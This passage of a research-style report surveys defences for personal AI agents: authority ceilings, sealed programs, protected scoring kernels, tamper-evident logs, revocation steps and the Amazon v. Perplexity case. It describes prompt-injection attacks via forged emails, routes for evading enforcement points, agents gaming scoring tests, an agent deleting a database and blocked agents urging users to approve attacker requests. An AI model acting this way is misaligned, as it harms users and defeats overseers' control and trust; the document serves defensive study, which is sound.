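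How a system responds to a blocked action also matters. The system in *APPA* (2026) can plan another way to finish the task. In one set of tests with different models, it completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for one version of FIDES. Permissive versions of the two systems completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. Without its recovery plans, APPA completed only 35.0% of tasks on a second benchmark, though attacks still failed. APPA's developers ran the comparison themselves, and other FIDES policies might do better.

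Longer tasks are harder to confine. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss of completed work grows with the number of tool calls a task needs. One likely reason is that each untrusted result can restrict what the agent may do with later ones. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss. For the invoice, one agent could read the mail and another, which never saw it, could make the payment.

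Completion rates can also hide how often the user has to step in, because a system that asks her to approve every exception may finish nearly all its tasks. *SPIDES* therefore counts the tasks each defence completes with at most *k* approvals, while requiring the same security guarantees from every defence. The same measure would suit SUDP and Progent, which can also leave the hardest decisions to the user.

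### A second source for the account number

The forged invoice succeeds when it is the only source of the account number. Stopping it requires a second source that the sender can't change, such as the account the user paid last time or a number she confirmed by phone. The assistant could then pay saved accounts without asking and hold the first payment to any new one.

SUDP shows the user the account number before she signs, and CaMeL records where that number came from, so the two could be combined in one prompt. The prompt could show that 9902 came from today's email and that her last payment to this plumber went to 4417. She could then spot the change without remembering either number.

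The list of saved accounts would then be part of the trusted core. It has to be stored where the agent can't write to it, and adding an account should require the user's approval. Otherwise, a malicious email could get account 9902 saved for a later payment.

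## Can an agent rewrite itself without gaining authority?

An agent can rewrite its instructions, its skills and much of its own code without gaining authority, as long as code that it can't edit checks every action against a limit that only the user can raise. Researchers have proved this for a simplified model of an agent, and several working systems use the same idea. None of those systems has a proof that covers the whole running program, and the limit doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it already has.

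### A ceiling that only the user can raise

Hossain and Mahmud's floor checks an agent's edits to its settings, but an agent with a shell can get around it. Another approach is to let the agent edit its own files freely and check its actions instead. If a skill tries to send mail, the same check applies no matter how the skill got into the agent's folder.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state this as a mathematical property. An effect is a result outside the agent that needs protection, such as a changed file or a sent message. When the user grants access, she fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of effects the agent may ever cause under that grant. The agent's active authority at time *t*, written *P*ₜ, may be smaller. For every action *a* that the agent takes in state *S*ₜ, the property requires

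Eff(*S*ₜ, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*

Req(*a*) is the set of effects that the enforcement point predicts the action will have, and Eff(*S*ₜ, *a*) is the set of effects it actually has. Self-modification changes *S*ₜ and may change *P*ₜ, but it does not change *B*.

Suppose the ceiling lets the assistant read the user's mail and edit one folder, and the assistant writes itself a skill that sends mail. Sending is not in *B*, so the enforcement point refuses it. But if the skill is labeled as a mail search and sends a message anyway, Req(*a*) omits the real effect, and the first link in the chain fails. The check therefore has to control what the action does, for example at the network connection, rather than rely on the tool's name.

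The check must also cover every action, since one unchecked route to the network is enough to send the message. The agent must not be able to edit the enforcement point or the stored copy of *B*. Otherwise, it could add mail sending to the ceiling, and every later check would pass.

Below the ceiling, authority can move. The agent may give up access at any time, but needs evidence to regain it or add more, such as a record of passing tests. Whatever it proposes, the enforcement point keeps only the part inside the ceiling:

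*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ<sup>prop</sup> ∩ *B*

If an agent can produce such evidence itself, for instance by running easy tests, the user should assume that a hijacked agent can gain every permission up to the ceiling. A condition the agent can't meet alone, such as a person's signature, can keep the most dangerous permissions out of reach. Zhang and Zhang also warn that evidence accumulates over a session, so active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there unless unused permissions lapse.

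A rewritten agent may stay under its ceiling and still not be the agent the user approved. Each grant therefore also lists the kinds of change to the agent it allows. If the agent switches to another company's model and the list doesn't allow that, the enforcement point suspends the grant, even though the switch gives the agent no new authority.

### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and Zhang prove that every protected effect falls within at least one ceiling the user issued, however often the agent changes itself. The proof needs six assumptions, and the last column gives an example of how each could fail for a personal assistant.

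| Assumption | What it requires | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Only actions that the enforcement point has admitted cause protected effects | A shell command reaches the network by an unchecked route |
| Sound view | The enforcement point never underestimates what the agent can now do | The harness loads a new tool without reporting it |
| Sound admission | The enforcement point admits an action only if its checks pass | A bug skips one of the checks |
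| Attenuating delegation | A sub-agent gets no more authority than its parent | A sub-agent inherits the whole browser session |
| Integrity | The agent can't change the enforcement point, its grants or its log | The grants are in a file that the agent can edit |
| One grant per action | A single grant covers everything an action does | An action reads under one grant and sends under another |

The sound view is the hardest to achieve. Zhang and Zhang show how data can leak without it, using a coding agent that may edit a project and run tests but has no network access. The agent adds a network service to its tools, and the harness loads it without notifying the enforcement point. The agent then runs the tests and sends their output to the new service. The enforcement point detects only a permitted local test, so it lets the data out each time the agent does this. OpenClaw applies most changes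 to its settings while it runs, so an outside monitor would have to detect each change before the agent's next action.

No program can work out exactly what an agent with a shell could achieve. A safe enforcement point therefore has to overestimate what the agent could do, so it refuses some harmless actions. Two changes that are each permitted, such as a new software package and a settings edit, can also open a route to the network when combined. Zhang and Zhang do not solve this problem. Their theorem gives the conditions a system must meet, but they ran no experiments to test whether any product meets them.

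### L3M's tokens and sealed programs

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working harness that a group at Amazon built around this kind of ceiling. The group wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can also check mathematical proofs.

A person writes the root grant, which might name one project folder, certain branches of its code and a few websites. When an agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each kind of access in its grant. Every operation on files, processes or the network requires the matching token, and the harness doesn't offer the model tools whose tokens the agent lacks. An agent can start sub-agents, but the harness refuses any request to give a sub-agent more access than its parent has.

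L3M sorts tools into four tiers by what they can do:

- **Jail** tools change nothing.
- **Tame** tools make changes that the harness can undo, or have their reach limited in advance by a token.
- **Feral** tools make changes that the harness can undo only in the agent's own state, after others may have seen them.
- **Wild** tools have neither an undo nor a token that limits them.

By default, a second model reviews each wild call, and a person decides only if the agent and the reviewer can't agree. Tame tools run without review, including those that fetch pages from approved websites and upload code to approved servers. Those actions can't be undone, but the user chose the destinations when she wrote the grant.

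An agent extends itself by writing a sealed program, a short Lean program that becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts. The harness makes three checks as it loads one:

1. It refuses programs that use unsafe functions or try to create their own tokens.
2. It requires the program to declare the kinds of access it uses. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access doesn't compile.
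3. It offers the program to the model only if the agent's existing tokens cover that access.

### What L3M's proofs cover

L3M's theorems are about individual checks in the code that runs, so they are more concrete than a theorem about a model of an agent. But each one still depends on something outside its proof.

| Claim | What Lean has proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| File tools stay inside the agent's folders | No path they accept climbs out of those folders | How the file system behaves, including links that the harness checks as it runs |
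| Tokens match the grant | Startup creates no token that the grant doesn't confer | Forged tokens, which an automatic check on the source code is meant to prevent |
| A sub-agent starts with no more than its parent has | The comparison of the two grants at the start | Wider grants that a person issues later |
| Sealed programs add no authority | The functions and values a program names directly are all on an approved list | Whether the whole loading process would contain a malicious program |

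Eisenach and colleagues say they have no safety theorem for a whole session. They argue but have not proved that the separate checks together confine the agent, and tests support parts of that argument. The trusted core includes the Lean compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git and the person who writes the grant.

The guarantee also depends on withholding the "wild" permission, which lets an agent use a shell with no sandbox. An agent with that permission could rewrite its own grant with a single command. Only the review could stop this, and the developers don't count review as a boundary.

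Confinement makes agents somewhat less capable. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

| Harness and tools | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, review off | 41.7% |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% |
| L3M with tame tools, no sealed programs | 24.3% |

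They conclude that tame tools can do about two thirds of what the shell does. Measured by successful attempts, the share is closer to half, with 18 for the tame tools and 34 for the shell. The gain from sealed programs, from 24.3% to 27.0%, is one extra task. L3M isn't tuned like a commercial product, which may explain some of the gap between it and Claude Code, but L3M itself does worse without the shell.

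### The same rule checked at run time

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies almost the same rule without Lean's proofs. It separates the actions a model can see and request from those it may carry out. Activating a skill gives the model new instructions and makes more tools visible, but adds no permissions. A tool the agent writes for itself can reach the rest of the system only through one controlled interface, where it is subject to the same checks as a built-in tool.

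An operation goes ahead only if the agent has a capability token for it, the task's ceiling allows it, the budget covers it, and a fixed policy or a person approves. Each condition is separate, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing token. Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't restore permissions that someone has since withdrawn.

The ceiling is strict only if the operator writes one for the task. Otherwise, Agent libOS records the starting permissions, and the operator can add to them later.

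In tests across 33 tasks, Zhang counted no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119. Twelve further workflows with real models also stayed within their limits. Zhang says these results describe the setups tested, not a general rate, and doesn't claim that Agent libOS matches the isolation of an operating-system sandbox. L3M checks much of what an agent-written tool can do before it runs, whereas Agent libOS relies on the interface to catch a forbidden action as the tool attempts it.

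### The Infinity Machine's protected kernel

In the Infinity Machine, the main danger is that an agent will corrupt the tests that decide whether its changes are improvements. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes it as a research agent that looks for better solutions to problems a program can check, such as designing smaller quantum circuits. It can also rewrite its prompts, tools, skills and notes, which Ganesan calls its genome. The agent can't write to the kernel, a set of programs that holds the scoring code, the budget, the rules for accepting changes and the version history. (This is not the kernel of an operating system.)

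A change to the genome goes through these steps:

1. A second agent reads records of recent runs and proposes one edit, with its reasons and the improvements it predicts.
2. The kernel rejects the edit if it touches anything outside the genome, changes even one byte of a kernel file or involves more than 12 files.
3. The kernel tests the edited agent on two sets of tasks, one of them held back from development. It rejects the edit if either score falls by more than 0.03 or the cost exceeds 1.5 times the current version's.
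4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review.
5. The kernel activates an accepted edit as a new version and keeps the old one, so that the operator can roll back.

Reviewing large gains is useful because a sudden jump may mean the agent has found a flaw in the test. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by deleting the markers its test relied on. The Infinity Machine records tool calls in the kernel, where agents can't remove them. When a problem has hidden data, agents see only a public score, and the result depends on a private score on that data.

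These protections keep the agent from editing the scoring code, but the code can still score incorrectly. Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually on the first attempt. In a separate mode, agents choose the problem and write the scoring program themselves. In one of the three runs, the score rewarded the wrong direction, and none of the automatic checks caught it.

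There is also little evidence about the approval process. In one example, the kernel enforced the cost limit by rejecting the system's attempt to adopt a set of working notes it had written for itself. Several of the system's best research results depended on changes that Ganesan made to the harness by hand, outside the approval process.

### A new skill that sends mail

Suppose an agent already has a key for a user's mail account and reads the mail through the provider's website. It then writes a skill that sends mail through the same site. Neither team tested this case, so the analysis below is based on the rules of each design.

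In L3M, the skill would be a sealed program. Writing the file is a tame action, so nobody reviews it. At the next start, the harness checks that the program declares network access and uses only approved functions. If the grant doesn't include network access, no token covers the program, and the harness doesn't offer it to the model as a tool.

But this user's grant already includes the mail provider's site, because the agent needs it to read her mail. The harness therefore accepts the program, and since the token limits which sites the program can connect to, the program counts as tame and can send mail without review. The token doesn't limit recipients, so the program can write to anyone. By L3M's definition the agent has gained no authority, although it can now do something the user may never have considered. A read-only key would prevent the program from sending mail.

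In the Infinity Machine, the skill would be an edit to the genome. It changes no kernel file, so it passes the policy check. It must also pass a test written for the skill, and the edited agent must keep its scores and costs within the limits. None of these steps compares the agent's permissions before and after the edit, so a well-built mail skill could pass them all.

The sandbox would stop the mail instead, because The Infinity Machine's local sandboxes have no network access and the skill could not reach the provider. If an operator gave a sandbox network access and a mail key, the approval process would not make up for the lost protection. Rolling back would remove the skill but would not recall the messages it had already sent.

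L3M checks a new program against the access a person has granted, while the Infinity Machine checks whether a new version works better without changing the scoring. An agent that holds a user's credentials needs a check like L3M's even if it also has one like the Infinity Machine's.

### NemoClaw's locked settings

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's installable, sandboxed version of OpenClaw, uses part of this design. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, the sandbox's folder rules and process limits stay fixed until the user creates a new sandbox. The user can change the network rules while the agent runs, but a gateway outside the sandbox enforces them. Keys for the model provider also stay outside the sandbox.

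The gateway can also allow only particular programs to reach a website. It takes a fingerprint of each program file on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes, so the agent can't swap an approved program for its own. But the fingerprint doesn't cover scripts that the program runs. If the user approves Python for a site, any Python script the agent writes may be able to reach that site.

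NVIDIA's claims about the agent's own configuration have become more cautious. An older version of *Security Best Practices* listed protection against configuration tampering among the controls that can't change while the agent runs. *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026), a promotional page from June, called the configuration folder "immutable" and said that even a hijacked agent can't relax its own policy. The current documentation describes only the folder layout as fixed while the agent runs, and adds that control of the configuration depends on which agent the user runs.

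A preview of NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls* describes OpenClaw's plugins, skills and hooks as writable. It also says that shells in the sandbox are intentionally given the token for OpenClaw's gateway. The agent can therefore still rewrite much of itself, and only the limits outside the sandbox are firm. That fits the fixed-ceiling design, but these pages are NVIDIA's descriptions of its own product and contain no proofs or results from attacks.

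If the mail skill tried to contact a provider that isn't on the list, NemoClaw would block the connection and ask the user. If she approved it, the address would be added to the policy and stay there through restarts, until she destroyed and recreated the sandbox. If she had already chosen NVIDIA's ready-made rules for Outlook, the agent would have access to email from the start. Another set of rules, for personal use, opens almost every internet address on the two standard web ports. In each case the user decides the limits on the agent's access, but the personal-use rules restrict it very little.

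### Harm below the ceiling, and above it

A fixed ceiling doesn't limit what the agent does with access it already has. A false memory about refunds, for example, changes the agent's behaviour without changing its authority. An agent can also leak private data by combining actions that are each permitted. Zhang and Zhang exclude such leaks from their theorem. Eisenach and colleagues have designed a way to measure how much private information each agent takes in and sends out, but L3M doesn't include it yet.

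L3M offers a way to limit what a malicious page can do. As in CaMeL, a separate model reads the untrusted text. A sealed program gives the page and one question to a sub-agent that has no project files or network access, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, though it may still be wrong. The protection is lost if the main agent reads the page itself.

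An error in the trusted core can break the ceiling without any change to the grant. In the theorem's counterexample, a single unreported tool is enough to break it. L3M reduces this risk by proving some checks correct and limiting the code that touches the operating system to a short list of modules. Its proofs don't cover faults in the Linux kernel, and a theorem about one check doesn't help if another part of the harness never calls that check.

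The user can also raise the ceiling by mistake. Every system here lets her or an operator raise it, and under the theorem a new grant is legitimate whatever led her to issue it. In Hossen's tests, agents whose actions had been blocked usually told the user to approve the attacker's request herself. NemoClaw's approval prompts could have the same weakness, and a careless approval there lasts as long as the sandbox.

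L3M partly addresses one form of this problem. Before an agent can run certain build files, a person has to approve them, and L3M records a fingerprint of the exact text she approved. If the agent later edits a file, its approval no longer applies. A similar rule for the mail skill could tie her approval to one version of the skill and one list of recipients. An attacker would then have to persuade her again for each change, but the design would not stop her from agreeing.

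## After an agent has acted, can its actions be attributed, revoked and undone?

Investigators can separate an agent's actions from its user's only if code outside the model recorded them at the time. The user can usually take away the agent's access, but she also has to find any access the agent set up elsewhere. She can restore the agent's files if she kept earlier versions, but she can't take back a message that a stranger has already read.

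### What the service's log shows

Suppose a malicious email hijacks a user's assistant for a few minutes. The assistant uses her signed-in browser to forward her new mail to a stranger and give an outside application access to her files. It also saves a false rule in MEMORY.md. Two days later she notices the forwarding and opens the mail provider's activity log. The log shows her account, laptop and usual IP address, because the browser sent the same credentials it sends when she uses it herself.

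In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) attacked agents that work by clicking and typing on a screen, chiefly OpenAI's Operator. In one kind of attack, a web page covers a real button with a false one, so the agent clicks something it did not intend to. The service still receives a valid click from a valid session. The researchers concluded that services can't reliably tell the user's actions from the agent's, which leaves investigators without a record of who acted.

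### A record that separates the user from the agent

A token that names the agent would put the agent in the log, but not the reason for its action. Surapani and colleagues list what a service or harness should be able to answer for each tool call: whose authority the agent used, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which target, within what limits and with what evidence. For the forwarding rule, a full record might look like this:

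| Part of the record | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account holder, signed in since 09:10 | The service |
| Agent and version | The assistant's ID, its model, and fingerprints of its harness, settings, instructions, memory and skills | The harness |
| Task | "Summarise today's mail", with a task number | The harness |
| Delegation chain | User to assistant, with no sub-agent | The server that issues tokens |
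| Action | Forward all new mail to a stated address | The service |
| Decision | Allowed, with the rule or person that allowed it | The enforcement point |

The version matters more for a self-modifying agent than for ordinary software. The assistant keeps the same name after it saves the false rule, but the fingerprint of MEMORY.md changes, so an investigator can date the edit and find the sessions that came after it.

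The delegation chain in this example looks proper, since the user did ask the assistant to handle her mail. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep a second history that records where each piece of information came from and where it could go. That history would show that the assistant read a stranger's email just before it turned on forwarding, which is strong circumstantial evidence, but not proof, that the email caused the action.

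No single party in the table holds the whole record. The harness could send the task number with each request, and the service could log it, so that an investigator can later match the harness's entries with the service's. A number is better than a description of the task, which would reveal to every service what the user is working on.

### Why the agent's own report won't do

An agent's own account of what happened may be unreliable because the same model writes it, possibly with the attacker's email still in its prompt. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database gave a plausible explanation that nobody could verify, and most of the blocked agents in Hossen's consent test ended up recommending the attacker's request to the user. After a long session, the harness may also have removed the relevant events from the prompt.

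A log that the agent can edit has the same weakness. OpenClaw keeps its session records outside the workspace, but the assistant may still be able to change them through its shell. A program outside the agent's reach should write the record and promptly copy it to another computer.

The model's written reasoning can still give investigators a lead. It can also contain file names and guesses about the user, and Jones, Severi and colleagues recommend protecting it as carefully as security logs.

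### Signed delegation records and ordinary logs

An ordinary log is a file to which a program adds a line for each event. Anyone who can write to the file can usually change an old line without leaving a trace. To make changes detectable, the program can compute a fingerprint for each entry that also covers the one before:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ∥ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *H* is a hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Changing the fifth entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An attacker who controls the whole file could recompute all the fingerprints, so the program has to send the latest one somewhere else regularly. The method can't reveal an action that the program never logged.

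A signed delegation record is a statement that a named agent may use certain rights until a certain time, signed by the user or by a server acting for her. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether its text has changed, without trusting the company that stores it. The record describes only what the agent was allowed to do, so an investigator needs to compare it with a log of what the agent did to find any action that went beyond the grant.

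Neither record proves that the user wanted the action. If she signed a permission for the agent to send mail for a week, her signature also covers a message that a stranger told the agent to send. Even if she signs each operation separately, she may sign the payment for the forged plumber's invoice.

A bank that treated this signature as proof of intent could hold her responsible for the theft. Surapani and colleagues want users to be able to contest an agent's actions. To make that possible, the record should also preserve the description she saw when she approved and show where the account number in that description came from.

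### Revoking access in order

The user in the mailbox example should revoke the agent's access before she looks for the damage, because an agent can use some kinds of access to create others.

1. **Stop the agent.** She should end its process from outside and turn off any automatic restart, because a chat message asking it to stop may depend on the model's cooperation. She should then copy its files and logs before changing them, since the clean-up could destroy evidence.
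2. **End its sessions.** Closing the browser isn't enough, because the login may remain valid at the service. She has to sign out all devices from the account's security page. This comes before the tokens because a signed-in session can often issue new ones.
3. **Cancel its tokens.** She should withdraw the assistant's access at each service, including any refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens. She also has to replace API keys and remove the agent's SSH keys from servers.
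4. **Find what survives.** Access that the agent gave to other people or programs may work without any of its own credentials.

Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. If such a token lasts an hour and the user revokes it after ten minutes, it can still work on those services for another 50 minutes. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the time a revoked token can still be used.

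If the agent has sent the user's keys to a stranger, he can still use them after she stops the agent, so she should sign out the sessions and cancel the keys immediately. She should do the same from her phone if she is away from the computer that runs the agent.

| What can survive | Why it still works | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| An application the agent approved | It has its own token | The account's list of connected applications |
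| A webhook or mail-forwarding rule | The service sends the data itself | Notification and mail settings |
| A scheduled job | A separate program starts it | The schedulers on the computer and in the cloud |
| A sub-agent | It may have its own process and token | The harness and the server that issues tokens |
| A new key or invited user | It is a separate way in | Security and sharing settings |

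Each of these items may have created others. For example, the approved application could have registered its own webhook, which would remain after the user disconnects the application. The search should therefore start with everything the agent created, then cover everything those items created, and so on until nothing new turns up. A program could do this if the delegation records are complete; otherwise, the user has to check each service by hand.

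When a service revokes a token, it could also cancel everything created with it. That would be safer after an attack, but it would also break things the user wants, such as a webhook that the agent properly set up for her accountant.

### Restoring instructions, memory and skills

Cancelling a token only changes a record on the service's computers, so the false rule stays in MEMORY.md on the laptop. When the user gives the assistant a new token, the assistant loads the old rule and may misuse the new access. An altered skill persists in the same way. The user should therefore repair the assistant's files before reconnecting any accounts.

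Repair is much easier if a program outside the agent saves each version of the agent's settings, instructions, memory and skills, and records the time of each change and the session that made it. The user can then compare versions and restore an earlier one. But if the agent can write to the version history, it could alter that too.

To undo an attacker's change to an assistant, the user needs to restore the last version from before that change, which may date from long before any harm occurred. If an attacker's email planted a rule on Monday and the assistant acted on it on Thursday, Wednesday's copy already contains the rule. OpenClaw's "last-known-good" copy of its settings can also contain the attacker's change.

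Rolling the agent back to Monday morning also removes every useful note saved since then. The user can read each note and restore the useful ones, which is practical for a few dozen lines of memory. Scripts attached to skills are harder to review, so reinstalling them from a trusted source is safer.

Restoring files doesn't undo changes outside them. In *Agents of Chaos*, the memory of an agent named Ash contained a link to a document that an outsider could edit, so restoring an old copy of the memory would still have led Ash to the outsider's new instructions. If a malicious script ran with full access to the user's laptop, it may have changed programs that the version history doesn't cover, and the user may need to reinstall the operating system.

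Restoring an agent from a saved copy also shouldn't restore permissions that have since been revoked. Agent libOS already enforces this rule. If the copy includes the list of allowed tools or recipients, restoring it could bring the revoked permissions back.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, for example by replacing an edited file with a saved copy. Some actions can only be remedied. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but the buyer may have to return the goods and wait for the money. Disclosure can't be reversed, and only some disclosures can be remedied. The user can change a leaked password so that it no longer works, but she has no similar remedy once a stranger has read her mail.

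Whether an action can be undone often depends on the service. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its API. With this kind of undo period, a service hides the data immediately but keeps it until the period ends. This limits the damage no matter why the agent deleted the data, and the service doesn't have to distinguish an agent's request from a person's.

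The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before it becomes permanent. A deletion on Friday evening could become permanent before anyone returns on Monday, so the service should also notify the owner through a channel the agent doesn't control. The agent's credential must not allow it to shorten the delay or permanently erase deleted data. Customers who delete data for privacy reasons will also want a way to erase it immediately, which should require a person to log in again.

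Delaying an action works well for deletions because the user rarely loses anything by waiting. It works less well for messages, and for purchases, where the item may sell out. For messages and purchases, checking the action beforehand is more useful than keeping a record of it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A service can apply stricter rules to agents, or record their actions separately, only if it can recognise them. Amazon has gone to court over a Perplexity shopping agent that it says hid that it was an agent. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the resulting decision as the first by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms.

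The agent is part of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. According to Smith's (2026) opinion for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Comet runs on the user's computer. When the agent shops, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own browser and account.

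Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal its Comet agent and allow Amazon to block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first detected and blocked the agent. Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect Comet, and the trial court counted the cost of that work towards the loss Amazon had to show.

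Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms, but had then not kept to that agreement. Amazon sued days later, in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone.

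Amazon argued that a customer can't give an outside company permission to enter a store that has refused it. In Amazon's view, Perplexity itself enters the store, because its servers direct the agent and the agent does far more than a browser that displays pages. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon as calling this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also complained of security risks and a worse shopping experience.

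Perplexity replied that the customer contacted Amazon's computers and that its own never did. It said she used software that has no intentions beyond her instructions, and compared this to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in her address and card details at checkout. It also accused Amazon of bullying and said Amazon really objected because agents don't look at advertisements.

In March 2026, a trial judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's store while the case continued, but called the decision close. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The federal hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that "whoever" means a person or company. On the facts before it, the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, using the agent as her tool. The court also worried that Amazon's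 reading of the law could expose customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity access the site.

The court decided who had accessed Amazon's computers and so did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a site's objection. In an earlier case, it had held a company called Power Ventures liable for continuing to act on Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Judge Smith treated that case as different, partly because the court had then assumed without discussion that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook.

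The ruling neither requires agents to identify themselves nor gives them a right to stay hidden. Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, and whether, on different facts, Perplexity itself could count as entering Amazon's servers. Attributing the access to the customer under this law doesn't make her responsible for everything a hijacked agent might do in her account.

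Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

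Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity employees, might be viable. In the latest ruling, issued no later than 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The judge did not decide whether Amazon is right about those claims.

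Constantin reports that in September Amazon used its terms of service to block another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, saying that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a store's refusal, as food delivery apps should with restaurants.

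A user may want agents to identify themselves without wanting stores to have the right to refuse them. When an agent identifies itself, the user has a clearer record if something goes wrong, but stores can also block the agent easily. As long as stores can refuse every agent that identifies itself, developers have a commercial reason to make their agents' requests look like the user's own.
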